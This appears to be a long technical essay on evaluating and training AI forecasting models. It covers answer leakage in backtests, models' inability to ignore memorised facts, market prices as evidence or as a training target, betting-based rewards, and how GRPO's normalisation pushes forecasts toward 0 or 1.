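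Some researchers generate questions from news articles, which mostly report things that happened. In one such dataset, weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test.

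Search engines also leak answers, even with a date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for 393 resolved Metaculus questions, limiting results to pages from before each question opened. A language model then checked the roughly 39,000 pages returned. For 41% of the questions, at least one page directly revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figure was 55%.

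Publishers had updated some of the pages, while others showed the wrong date or displayed an old article beside links to new ones. A page can also leak the answer by leaving something out. If a 2021 question asks whether the US and Iran will go to war by 2024, a timeline of their conflict that runs to 2025 and mentions no war strongly suggests that the answer is no.

Leaked answers can improve scores a lot. On 93 questions with at least one answer-revealing page, the model gpt-oss-120b had an average Brier score of 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read the pages with major leaks. The researchers chose these questions because they had leaks, so the effect on an ordinary backtest is probably smaller.

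Removing pages that leak information helps, but it also removes good evidence. Ma and colleagues had a second model screen date-filtered search results, and it kept only 40% to 43% of them. GLM-5 scored 45 without search, 56 with the screened results and 72 with the date filter alone. Leakage doesn't account for the whole 16-point difference, because the screen also discarded legitimate pages such as schedules of future events. But the difference was at least 12 points for each of the four models tested this way, which is more than the 11 points between the best and worst of the 27 model set-ups in the main test. Scores from backtests with different filters are therefore hard to compare.

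Screening can't fix the order of the results either. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. Even if the pages are old, today's search engine ranks them, so their order can reflect later events.

### Asking a model to forget

A developer can't remove a news report from a model's weights as easily as from its search results. Stated training cut-offs are also unreliable. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with an official cut-off of October 2023 described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023 when the prompt gave its cut-off as November. They acknowledge that the model may have guessed the date, since people were already discussing a visit in October.

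A simple remedy is to tell the model to ignore what it knows. One prompt in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) includes the instruction "you must assume you never learned it" for anything after the cut-off. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such instructions work, using nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. The instruction was to use only knowledge from before 2023. Of the questions, 201 had resolved before every model's training cut-off, so the models had probably seen the answers, and the other 276 had resolved after all the cut-offs.

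If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores. The later questions weren't much harder, since early human forecasts on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 provide another check, because they came after GPT-5.1's cut-off but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek did better on them, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions neither model could have seen.

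The models' written reasoning showed little sign of this. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the reasoning passed a check for information from after the cut-off. Yet the gap between the two sets was 0.097 for these models, compared with 0.067 for the others.

Better prompts help somewhat. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that had models first restate their cut-off and then recall a relevant fact from before it. On questions where later events affect the answer only indirectly, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 51% to 66%. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step instead lowered the rate to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the events the model was supposed to ignore.

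In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" works better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and that both work better before the question than after it. They also trained two small models to judge whether an answer relies on later information, which reduced average leakage by 42 and 38 percentage points. However, they measured leakage from the models' written answers, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model's probability can reflect a later fact that the model doesn't mention.

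Developers can also test for memory directly. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives a model a company's name and a date, but no news, and asks what it recalls. A model that has never read about that day should decline to answer, so one that confidently picks a direction for the share price probably remembers something. Lee and colleagues propose training forecasters on past events that the models recall poorly, and such a test could help find those events.

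### The reported number and the internal one

A model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what its forecast is based on, so some researchers examine its internal activations. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. It answers open questions, such as where a match will take place, and states the probability that its answer is right. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that uses these activations to predict whether the answer will turn out to be correct, without changing the model.

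On 302 test questions, with ten attempts at each, the model was overconfident. When it gave an answer a probability of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at about 0.75 it was right only 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.093 for the probabilities it stated and 0.044 for the probe.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model's overconfidence is more a failure of self-report than of self-knowledge. That goes a little beyond this result, because the probe was no better than the stated numbers at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probe was trained on graded answers, which show how often the model is right, and anyone with those grades could correct the stated numbers directly, for example by replacing 0.93 with 0.70. In a separate test on mathematics problems, this kind of correction was slightly better calibrated than the probe for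 one of the two models. The evidence for unreported knowledge is stronger for another model, GLM-4.5-Air. Given one right and one wrong answer, its probe ranked the right one higher 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the stated numbers.

They also removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than 0.05, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. Changes in the forecast correlated more strongly with changes in the probe's output (0.57) than with changes in the reasoning (0.22). Removing articles is therefore a better way to find out which ones a forecast depends on than reading the model's explanation.

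At least one model mostly forms its forecast before it starts reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues had a larger model from the same family answer immediately, and its answer matched the one it most often reached after reasoning on 67% of the test questions. Its confidence was also nearly the same, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the candidates the model was considering, so it lacked evidence.

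A probe can't supply that evidence. If a model has only the public record, its activations can't reveal whether the rocket passed, and the best probability a probe could recover is 0.62. In a backtest, a probe might show that a model has memorized an outcome missing from its answer, but these experiments varied the prompt and didn't change what the model had memorized.

### Keeping the answer out of reach

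The surest way to prevent leakage is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. The rocket's test result may already exist, but no document or memory can contain the outcome of a launch that hasn't taken place. However, some of these questions take months or years to resolve, and developers who want results soon will favour the ones that resolve quickly. The same conditions also can't be recreated for a model released later.

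A frozen collection of documents makes the conditions repeatable. Forecast-Dojo has 18.8 million news articles from a crawl that ran from March 2025 to May 2026, and lets a model search only those dated on or before the day of the forecast. Once the crawler has saved a page, later edits don't affect the saved copy, but a page saved months after its stated publication date could already contain information from after the forecast date. The collection contains only news, so a model can't look up a company filing or an election board's spreadsheet.

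Freezing documents does not remove what a model learned in training. Forecast-Dojo's test events all closed by the end of May 2026, so models with later training data may have learned their outcomes. Ye and colleagues also removed events from the test if traders were already nearly certain of the outcome that then occurred. Under that rule, an event that traders put at 97% is removed if it happens but can stay if it doesn't, which makes surprises more common in the test than in the world.

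Ma and colleagues use a question only if the model's training cut-off is no later than the last day it may search, so that its weights don't contain later facts. This lets them reuse old questions with live web search, but it leaves the newest models with the fewest questions. It also depends on accurate cut-offs. Of the search results they audited after screening, 1.37% still contained later facts.

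Developers can instead train models whose knowledge stops at an earlier date. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, using about 2,000 GPU hours each. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) offers a model whose knowledge stops in 1999, which leaves more than two decades of events for backtests.

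This approach produces weaker models. The DatedGPT models have only 1.3 billion parameters and score about 23% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. They are more useful for measuring the effect of hindsight. Yan and colleagues had models judge whether 61,290 news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price, and compared models trained on data from the period with models that weren't. A one-standard-deviation increase in the part of the judgments that came only from the later training data corresponded to about 0.26 percentage points of additional next-day return, which no investor at the time could have earned.

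## The market price as evidence and as target

A forecaster can often look up a market price, which can carry information that no news search would find. Suppose an employee leaks the result of the rocket test only to traders, and the leaked result has an 80% chance of being correct whether the rocket passed or failed. Traders will hear of a pass in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of cases, and the rocket really did pass in 0.48/0.56, or about 86%, of those. If traders hear of a pass, a fair price, meaning the probability their evidence supports, is therefore 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.857 = 0.80.

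| Leaked result | How often | Probability that the rocket passed | Fair price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 56% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Fail | 44% | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The average price is 0.56 × 0.80 + 0.44 × 0.39 = 0.62. An outsider who can't see the price should report 0.62, even though the actual price is either 0.80 or 0.39. An outsider who can see the price and has no further information should copy it. Copying lowers the expected Brier score from 0.236 to 0.194, which removes about a third of the reducible part.

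A forecaster with separate evidence can do better than copying the market price. The technician who heard the engines, for example, is 80% sure of a pass and would forecast 0.76 without a market. If the price is 0.80, the odds of a pass based on the traders' evidence are 6 to 1. The engine noise raised the technician's own odds from 1.5 to 4, a factor of 2.67. If errors in the two clues are independent, the combined odds are 16 to 1 and the right forecast is 0.86. This is higher than both 0.76 and 0.80, so averaging the two would give too low a forecast. If the leak came from someone who heard the same engines, the clues overlap and the forecast should move less.

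### Agreement as the goal

So far, the price has been evidence about the launch. A developer could instead grade forecasts by how close they come to the price, which would change the best report for anyone who knows more than the traders. Suppose the forecaster can't see the price, and the grader uses the squared distance between the forecast and the price.

| Forecaster | Best report, graded on the outcome | Best report, graded on the price |
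|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Engineer, rocket passed | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Engineer, rocket failed | 0.20 | 0.47 |

The engineer's reports in the last column are averages of 0.80 and 0.39, weighted by how likely the leak is to be right. An engineer who can see the price should repeat it, which sometimes means reporting 0.80 for a rocket that failed its test. Even the outsider's report changes under absolute distance, to 0.80, because that is the more common of the two prices.

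Agreement with the market price can still be a useful stand-in for accuracy when outcomes are months away. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents search the news separately and a supervising model reconciles their answers. Measured against the prices of 1,750 markets that were still open, its error was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without, so it seems safe to conclude that search helped. But the same test would give the system a worse score wherever it had information that the price didn't reflect.

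### How a price forms

Every "yes" contract has a matching "no" contract, and a pair costs $1 because exactly one of the two will pay out. The price of each contract depends on how much money traders put on each side.

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, assumes that traders care only about expected profit and bet their whole budgets. At a price m, a dollar buys 1/m "yes" contracts or 1/(1 − m) "no" contracts. If a share s of the money goes on "yes", the two sides match when

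s/m = (1 − s)/(1 − m)

which means s = m. So a price of 0.80 tells us that people with 80% of the money think the launch is more likely to succeed than the price implies. It doesn't tell us their average belief. Suppose traders with 80% of the money put success at 0.82 and the rest put it at 0.20. The price is 0.80, but the average belief, weighted by money, is about 0.70. In general the average can lie anywhere between m² and 2m − m², which for a price of 0.80 is between 0.64 and 0.96. Manski concludes that it is dangerous to call prices "market probabilities" without saying how traders behave.

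Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that hardly anyone bets everything they have. If traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, someone with belief b and wealth w buys

w(b − m) / (m(1 − m))

contracts, where a negative number means betting on "no". These purchases add up to zero only when m equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. The traders in the last example would then produce a price of 0.70.

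Other attitudes to risk usually give similar prices. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated traders whose beliefs spanned ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average belief, with larger gaps near 0 and 1 and for Manski's all-in bettors. They also estimated the average belief on the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, when a contract on George W. Bush traded at 0.55 and 62% of people in polls thought he was more likely to win. Under a range of assumptions about risk and the spread of opinion, they put it between 0.54 and 0.59. This estimate assumes that traders and poll respondents held similar beliefs.

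Even a price that matches the traders' average belief can fail to reflect everything they collectively know. If half the money belongs to people like the technician and half to people who heard the leak, the average belief is 0.78, but their combined evidence supports 0.86. The price reaches 0.86 only if traders also learn from one another's bets.

### Risk, costs and long shots

Some people trade for reasons other than profit. An insurer that would have to pay for a lost satellite may buy "no" contracts as protection, even at a price somewhat above the probability of failure, which pushes the price of "yes" down. *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* (2024) distinguishes real probabilities from market probabilities, which include a premium for such risks. There should be no premium when the outcome doesn't otherwise affect anyone's finances, such as whether the number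 of sunspots in some period will be odd or even.

A price can also stay too high because traders must wait for their money. Suppose an event a year away has a 2% probability, the contract costs 4 cents and the platform pays no interest. Someone who bets against the event puts up 96 cents and gets back 98 on average, a return of 2.1%. If a savings account pays 4%, nobody has a financial reason to correct the price, even though it is twice the probability. For a launch next month, the same interest rate yields only about a third of a cent per dollar, so the wait hardly affects the price.

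Traders also leave small pricing errors alone when trading is expensive. If "yes" costs 0.81 and "no" costs 0.21, a trader whose credence is between 0.79 and 0.81 can't expect to gain from buying either. Fees widen that band. In a market where few people trade, the last price may be older than the latest news. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) uses prices from the exchange Kalshi to study expectations of inflation. It lists stale quotes and limited depth among the reasons not to read those prices as pure probabilities, and it relies on hourly figures and patterns that recur across many data releases instead of single prices.

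The best-known distortion is *longshot bias*, in which bets on unlikely outcomes lose more than other bets. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) examined 588 million trades on Polymarket up to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, and purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.83 cents per dollar. The losses also appeared in markets with no reported fees, so fees can't fully explain them.

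The effect depends heavily on how one weights the contracts. The loss on cheap contracts was 6.3 cents per dollar when every contract had equal weight. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe first pooled related contracts, such as all the candidates in one election, and then gave each event equal weight, cheap contracts made a profit of 4.1 cents. The confidence interval around the 19.3-cent figure includes zero because a few events attracted so much of the money. Politics and crypto contracts showed the usual bias, but sports contracts didn't.

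The bias has little effect on a forecaster's score. If buyers of 5-cent contracts lose 19% on average, the event happens about 4% of the time instead of the 5% the price implies. Losses of that size would ruin someone who buys such contracts regularly, but correcting the forecast improves the expected Brier score by only about 0.0001.

Prices can also be biased across a whole subject. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) compared prices with outcomes for 65 Polymarket contracts on whether one side in the war in Ukraine would capture or hold a given place by a given date. They used prices from about eight dates per contract and found that these overestimated Russian captures by 3.5 percentage points. However, their significance test treats the dates as separate observations, and only three of the 65 contracts resolved "yes". Two or three more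 "yes" resolutions would have erased the bias. The contracts also concern a single war, so one unexpectedly slow campaign could account for much of the bias.

The same study shows that measuring bias against a market price can mislead when the price itself is wrong. Khandoga and colleagues found that models given English-language news put the probability of Russian capture 3.4 points above the market price, and they describe this bias as nearly matching the market's own error. But if the price was already 3.5 points too high, those models were about 7 points above the outcomes, and a model with no measured bias would still have been 3.5 points too high.

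Prices in busy markets on familiar events can be very good forecasts. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, checked Polymarket prices for 1,136 contracts on basketball games in the 2026 season. The prices were close to calibrated, and a correction fitted to earlier seasons improved them little. Their Brier score improved slightly as the game approached, from 0.205 a day before to 0.200 an hour before.

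### AI forecasters against prices

Alur and colleagues built a test from 322 markets that resolved between early April and late May 2025. They excluded sport and weather markets, and any market that had been open for less than a week or had traded fewer than 5,000 contracts. They asked about each market on five dates, which gave 1,610 questions. The AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. The best weighted average of the two, with about one third of the weight on the forecaster and two thirds on the price, scored 0.106. So the forecaster's predictions contained information that the price didn't, even though they were less accurate overall.

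These questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would, because they come in groups of five and cover seven weeks of politics and economics. The researchers also ran a live test, which rules out leakage. On the 64 markets that closed in time, the forecaster scored 0.100 and the price scored 0.111, a difference that could easily be luck.

On 76 easier market questions from ForecastBench, the result was reversed. The forecaster scored 0.075 and the price scored 0.097, and adding the price to the forecast didn't help. But Alur and colleagues also report that their system scored 0.085 without the price in its prompt and 0.075 with it. The version in the comparison therefore appears to have used the price already, which would explain why adding it again didn't help.

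Good Judgment has complained that some models do little more than repeat the market price. ForecastBench's prompts include the price from ten days before the forecast is due, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that an entry submitting that price unchanged would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better and always saying 50% scores 50. On 11 August 2026, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored 70.9 or lower. ForecastBench's own baseline models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so the models given the price would typically have scored higher by copying it. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

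Dominus also reports that, of 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did demonstrably better, after correcting for multiple tests. Dominus describes this as losing to the price the entries were shown, but its method compares them with the price on the due date. That price is ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084, so some of the 442 may have been as accurate as the price in their prompts.

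Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the newer price by 0.022 and 0.017, but both results are significant only without the correction. Dominus defends reporting them because other people had singled out those two entries beforehand. That is a fair argument, though the superforecasters' result is based on only 57 questions. Half of the benchmark's market questions had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, which left little room for improvement.

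How a model uses a market price depends partly on its instructions. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 856 Kalshi markets about whether a company would say a particular word on its next earnings call. The model received recent news and the previous call's transcript.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without the price | 0.1991 |
| Model with the price as one more item in the prompt | 0.1674 |
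| Model told to start from the price and update it | 0.1470 |
| Price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% price, 30% updated forecast | 0.1392 |

The updated forecasts were better calibrated than the price but had a worse Brier score. When the two fell on opposite sides of 50%, the price was closer to the outcome in 42 of 70 cases. The model was closer more often only where the price was between 50% and 70%, in 22 of 38 cases. The mixture's advantage over the price is 0.001, and I wouldn't put much weight on it because the 856 markets come from only 70 earnings calls. However, a weighted average always lies between its two inputs, so it may miss some of what a model with independent evidence could add, as it would for the technician.

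Jia and colleagues tested whether a model can forecast better from a market's trading history than its latest price does. They sampled 120 resolved markets at three points while each was open, trained models on 84 of the markets and tested them on 18. The last price scored slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.162 against 0.173 for the best trained model, a small neural network. The network was slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, so its weakness was calibration. With 54 test examples, the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The models were given no news, so the result is weak evidence about forecasters that read it.

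### Rewards for beating the market

A developer who wants a model to provide information beyond the market price could let it bet and reward it with the profit. Whether this encourages honest forecasts depends on how the forecast determines the size of the bet.

In 1956 John Kelly worked out how to bet so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run, which means maximising its expected logarithm. Ignoring fees, a Kelly bettor with forecast q in effect puts a fraction q of their money on "yes" and 1 − q on "no". The money is multiplied by q/m if the launch succeeds and by (1 − q)/(1 − m) if it fails. For someone whose credence is p, the expected change in log wealth is

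p ln(q/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/(1 − m))

This is the expected log score of the forecast minus the expected log score of the price. The forecast can't affect the second term, so the best report is q = p, as under the log score. This holds even for an outsider who can't see the price and reports 0.62, although that outsider should expect to lose about 0.09 in log wealth per launch to traders who heard the leak.

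*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduced the benchmark Prophet Arena, bets a fixed $1 on whichever side looks cheaper given the forecast and averages the returns. Suppose the price is 0.80 and the technician's credence is 0.86. A $1 bet on "yes" has an expected profit of 0.86/0.80 − 1, or 7.5 cents, whether the technician reports 0.81 or 0.99. An honest report therefore maximizes expected profit, but so does any other report on the same side of the price. The average is also very noisy, because a single winning $1 bet at a price of 5 cents makes a profit of $19.

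A third option is to buy more contracts the further the forecast is from the price. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, show that for every proper scoring rule there is a matching way to size bets. With enough liquidity, it has a positive expected profit whenever the forecaster's expected score beats the price's. For the Brier score, the number of "yes" contracts is proportional to q − m. If it is 2(q − m), the profit is

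2(q − m)(y − m) = (m − y)² − (q − y)² + (q − m)²

The first two terms on the right are the forecast's improvement on the price's Brier score. The last term is a bonus for disagreeing with the price, and it can make a bad forecast profitable. In one example from the paper, the price is 0.5, the true probability is 0.6 and the forecaster reports 0.9. The forecast is much less accurate than the price, but it makes money because it and the true probability are both above the price.

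That is fine for a trader who already has a forecast and wants to use it. It would be a mistake as a training reward, because the expected profit, 2(q − m)(p − m), keeps rising as the forecast moves away from the price in the right direction. The table shows the technician's expected rewards at a price of 0.80.

| Report | Kelly bet, change in log wealth | Fixed $1 stake | 2(q − m) contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
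| 0.75 | −0.024 | −$0.30 | −$0.006 |
| 0.81 | 0.004 | $0.075 | $0.001 |
| 0.86 (honest) | 0.012 | $0.075 | $0.007 |
| 0.95 | −0.046 | $0.075 | $0.018 |

Only the Kelly column is highest at the honest report. The last column would also peak there if the bets moved the price against the bettor by the right amount. Gu and colleagues point out that this happens with an automated market maker, a program that sells contracts at a price that rises with each purchase. The extra cost exactly cancels the bonus for disagreement, so only the improvement in score remains. Kalshi and Polymarket instead match buyers with sellers, so the cost depends on the available offers.

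A Kelly bettor makes money on average when their forecast has a better log score than the market price, but a forecast can beat the price on the Brier score and still have a worse log score. Gu and colleagues describe an event with three outcomes where the forecast has the better Brier score but gives 4% to an outcome whose true probability is 80%, while the price gives it 10%. A Kelly bettor using that forecast loses money on average.

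Real trading profit depends on more than the forecast. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) held the forecaster fixed and found that rules for choosing bets, sizing them and limiting risk materially improved results in a replay of past markets, though on a modest sample. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), models trade with real money and also have to manage a portfolio and decide when to buy and sell. On one leaderboard that Gu and colleagues cite, every AI agent lost money even though several had better scores than the market. Jia and colleagues' basketball trading model made money on the 2025 games they used to select it but lost money after costs in 2026. A developer who rewards profit will therefore train a model to trade, and its forecasts may or may not be useful.

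### When to defer to the price

Anyone without special knowledge should probably start from the price of a liquid market. Most ForecastBench entries would have scored better by copying the market price, and even the AIA Forecaster warranted only a third of the weight when combined with prices from liquid markets. The case for starting from the price is weaker for thin markets, for prices near 0 and 1, and for contracts that won't pay out for years.

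Deferring to the market price also has drawbacks that a leaderboard can hide. Alur and colleagues warn that access to prices can mask differences in ability that matter on questions with no market. Most questions that a company or government needs answered are of this kind. A ForecastBench baseline model that scores 68 with a price and 51.5 without one would be of little use on those questions. Even where a market exists, someone who can already see the price learns nothing from a forecast that repeats it.

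An older objection to relying on prices comes from the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued in 1980 that a price can't reflect everything people could pay to find out. If it did, nobody could profit from paying for information, so nobody would pay, and the information would never reach the price.

Suppose nothing has leaked about the rocket's test, the launch contract trades at 0.62, and discovering the result would cost $1,000. Someone who learns that the rocket passed can buy "yes" contracts and expect to gain 28 cents on each, while someone who learns that it failed can buy "no" contracts and expect to gain 42 cents. With a 60% chance of a pass, the average gain is 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.4 × 0.42, or 33.6 cents per contract. If 5,000 contracts are on offer near the current price, investigating brings in about $1,680, which is more than it costs. If there are only 2,000,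 it brings in $672, so nobody investigates and the price stays at 0.62. An AI system that could find the result for $50 would profit in either market, but only if it looked for the result instead of copying the price.

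## Training on what happened

A developer who doesn't want a model to imitate traders can train it on outcomes instead. Outcomes don't depend on what traders knew, and every resolved question has one. But an outcome is always 1 or 0, while the best forecast for the rocket is 0.62. A model can learn to report 0.62 from these labels only if the training method preserves the relative sizes of the rewards.

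The usual method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and a program makes the better ones more likely in future. For forecasting, it works like this:

1. The developer picks a resolved question and gives the model evidence from before the forecast date.
2. The model writes several answers, each with its own reasoning and probability. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
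3. A program scores each answer against the outcome, for example with the Brier score reversed so that higher is better.
4. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score. The difference is the answer's *advantage*.
5. The program adjusts the model's weights so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

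Suppose the model answers the rocket question four times. The last column of the table weights a success by 0.62 and a failure by 0.38.

| Forecast | Advantage if the launch succeeds | Advantage if it fails | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.12 | +0.23 | +0.011 |
| 0.6 | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.025 |
| 0.7 | +0.04 | −0.01 | +0.019 |
| 0.9 | +0.12 | −0.33 | −0.054 |

The highest forecast always scores best when a launch succeeds and the lowest when it fails, so 0.6 never scores best on a single launch. But compared with 0.6, a forecast of 0.9 loses much more from a failure than it gains from a success, and 0.6 scores better on average.

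To see where this process settles, take a forecast q and raise it slightly. The reward changes at a rate of 2(1 − q) after a success and −2q after a failure. The average push is

0.62 × 2(1 − q) − 0.38 × 2q = 2(0.62 − q)

which is upward below 0.62, downward above it and zero at 0.62.

Each launch happens only once, so the averaging has to be over many launches that look alike to the model. If public records contain a clue about which rockets passed their tests, the model can learn to tell those launches apart from the others and forecast them differently. Without such a clue, training on outcome labels leads the model to the credence its evidence supports instead of the chance.

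Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, tried this on real events. They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, picked a random forecast date for each, and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the reversed Brier score. On 1,265 later questions, the best training algorithm lowered the model's Brier score from 0.215 to 0.199. Adding about 100,000 machine-written training questions and combining seven forecasts per question lowered it to 0.190. That was better than the 0.202 scored by OpenAI's o1, probably a much larger model, but much worse than the market price's 0.151.

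In a simulation that bought one contract per question, the model still made $52 on stakes of $433. Almost all of the profit came from questions priced between 0.40 and 0.60.

### Seeing the same question twice

Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, in date order. They warn that on a second pass the model "learns the future". The first time it sees a launch, the launch is one of many similar ones, and the best report is 0.62. If it recognises the launch the next time, the best report is 1 or 0, because that launch always has the same outcome. Remembering the outcome improves its training score but doesn't help it forecast new launches. If it reports 1 for a new launch, its expected Brier score is 0.38, instead of the 0.236 it would get by reporting 0.62.

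They give no figures for this effect, and other experiments suggest that repetition is sometimes harmless. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) made five passes over 52,000 questions and still improved calibration on later events. They attached a random number of news excerpts, from zero to five, to each question, which may have made repeated questions harder to recognise. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) made 16 passes over data from biology experiments, and their well-calibrated models did best on unseen cases at the fifteenth pass. To guard against memorisation, a developer can test the model on later questions during training and stop when the score gets worse.

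Even a single pass through the training questions can reveal outcomes if the questions are related. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a model learns who won an election and then has to forecast the primaries that came before it. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but the model then always has recent outcomes in its weights and practises only short-range forecasts. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order, so leakage may be a small problem when a dataset covers thousands of mostly separate events.

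### Dividing by the spread

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, can push forecasts to 0 or 1 even if the model never sees a question twice. It follows the steps above but also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. This keeps any one question from dominating training, and researchers have used it successfully for mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. When the answer is a probability, the division removes the information that makes 0.62 the best report.

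Suppose all the forecasts in a group are close to q, and answer i reports q + eᵢ, where eᵢ is small. After outcome y, the reward for answer i differs from the reward for q by about 2(y − q)eᵢ. The standard deviation of the rewards is therefore about 2|y − q| times the standard deviation of the e's. Dividing one by the other gives

advantage of answer i ≈ (sign of y − q) × (eᵢ − average e) / (standard deviation of the e's)

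The size of the error has cancelled out and only its direction is left, which is up after every success and down after every failure. On the rocket, the average push is

0.62 × (+1) + 0.38 × (−1) = 0.62 − 0.38 = +0.24

The current forecast q doesn't appear in this result, so the push is the same wherever the model starts.

| Current forecast | Average push without the division | Average push with it |
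|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| 0.62 | 0 | +0.24 |
| 0.75 | −0.26 | +0.24 |
| 0.90 | −0.56 | +0.24 |

Absolute error would give the same push, so the division in effect replaces a strictly proper rule with one under which the best report is 1. Switching to the log score doesn't help, because its reward also rises with q after a success and falls with q after a failure, and the division keeps only those directions.

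The derivation assumes that the forecasts in a group are close together. Bereket and Leskovec found that the divided advantages are nearly right when the forecasts are spread evenly across the whole range, and that the bias appears as the model's forecasts converge. A little convergence is enough to produce it. In the group of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the division raises the average advantage of 0.9 from the lowest of the four to +0.22, just behind 0.7 at +0.24.

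Bereket and Leskovec tested the effect on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes". Their model was a table that chose a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category, and the reward was the log score. With GRPO, the model ended at 0.01 for every category with a true rate below one half and at 0.99 for every category with a rate above it. The calibration gap, which is the average distance between forecasts and frequencies, was 0.239. That is about what such forecasts should produce if the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without GRPO's division step, the gap was 0.002.

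They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The calibration gap was 0.292 when GRPO divided by the spread and 0.036 when it didn't. PPO and RLOO, two other common algorithms that don't divide by the spread, had gaps about as small as GRPO without the division. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in all four cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

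Forecasts of world events show the same pattern. In the 2025 Polymarket experiment, 39.3% of forecasts from ordinary GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0% or 100%. The model gave zero probability to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press conference, which was unlikely but possible. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues then penalized such text and used the larger training set, and 13.1% of the resulting forecasts were extreme.

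A later experiment left the division out from the start. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions that a program had generated from news articles. The model answered each question four times, and the reward was the log score. Training improved its Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions by 27%, from 0.2472 to 0.1793. Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times as large and did not get this training, scored 0.2111. On 500 new machine-generated questions, training improved the smaller model's score from 0.2432 to 0.1979.

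The untrained model was a weak starting point, with a Brier score close to the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% every time. Its calibration gap on the Metaculus questions was 0.2175. The square of that gap, about 0.047, is roughly the minimum that miscalibration added to its score. Correcting its stated probabilities could therefore have lowered the score to about 0.20 without improving its judgement of any event. Most of the 27% improvement may have come from learning how confident to be rather than from learning to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

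### Errors in the labels

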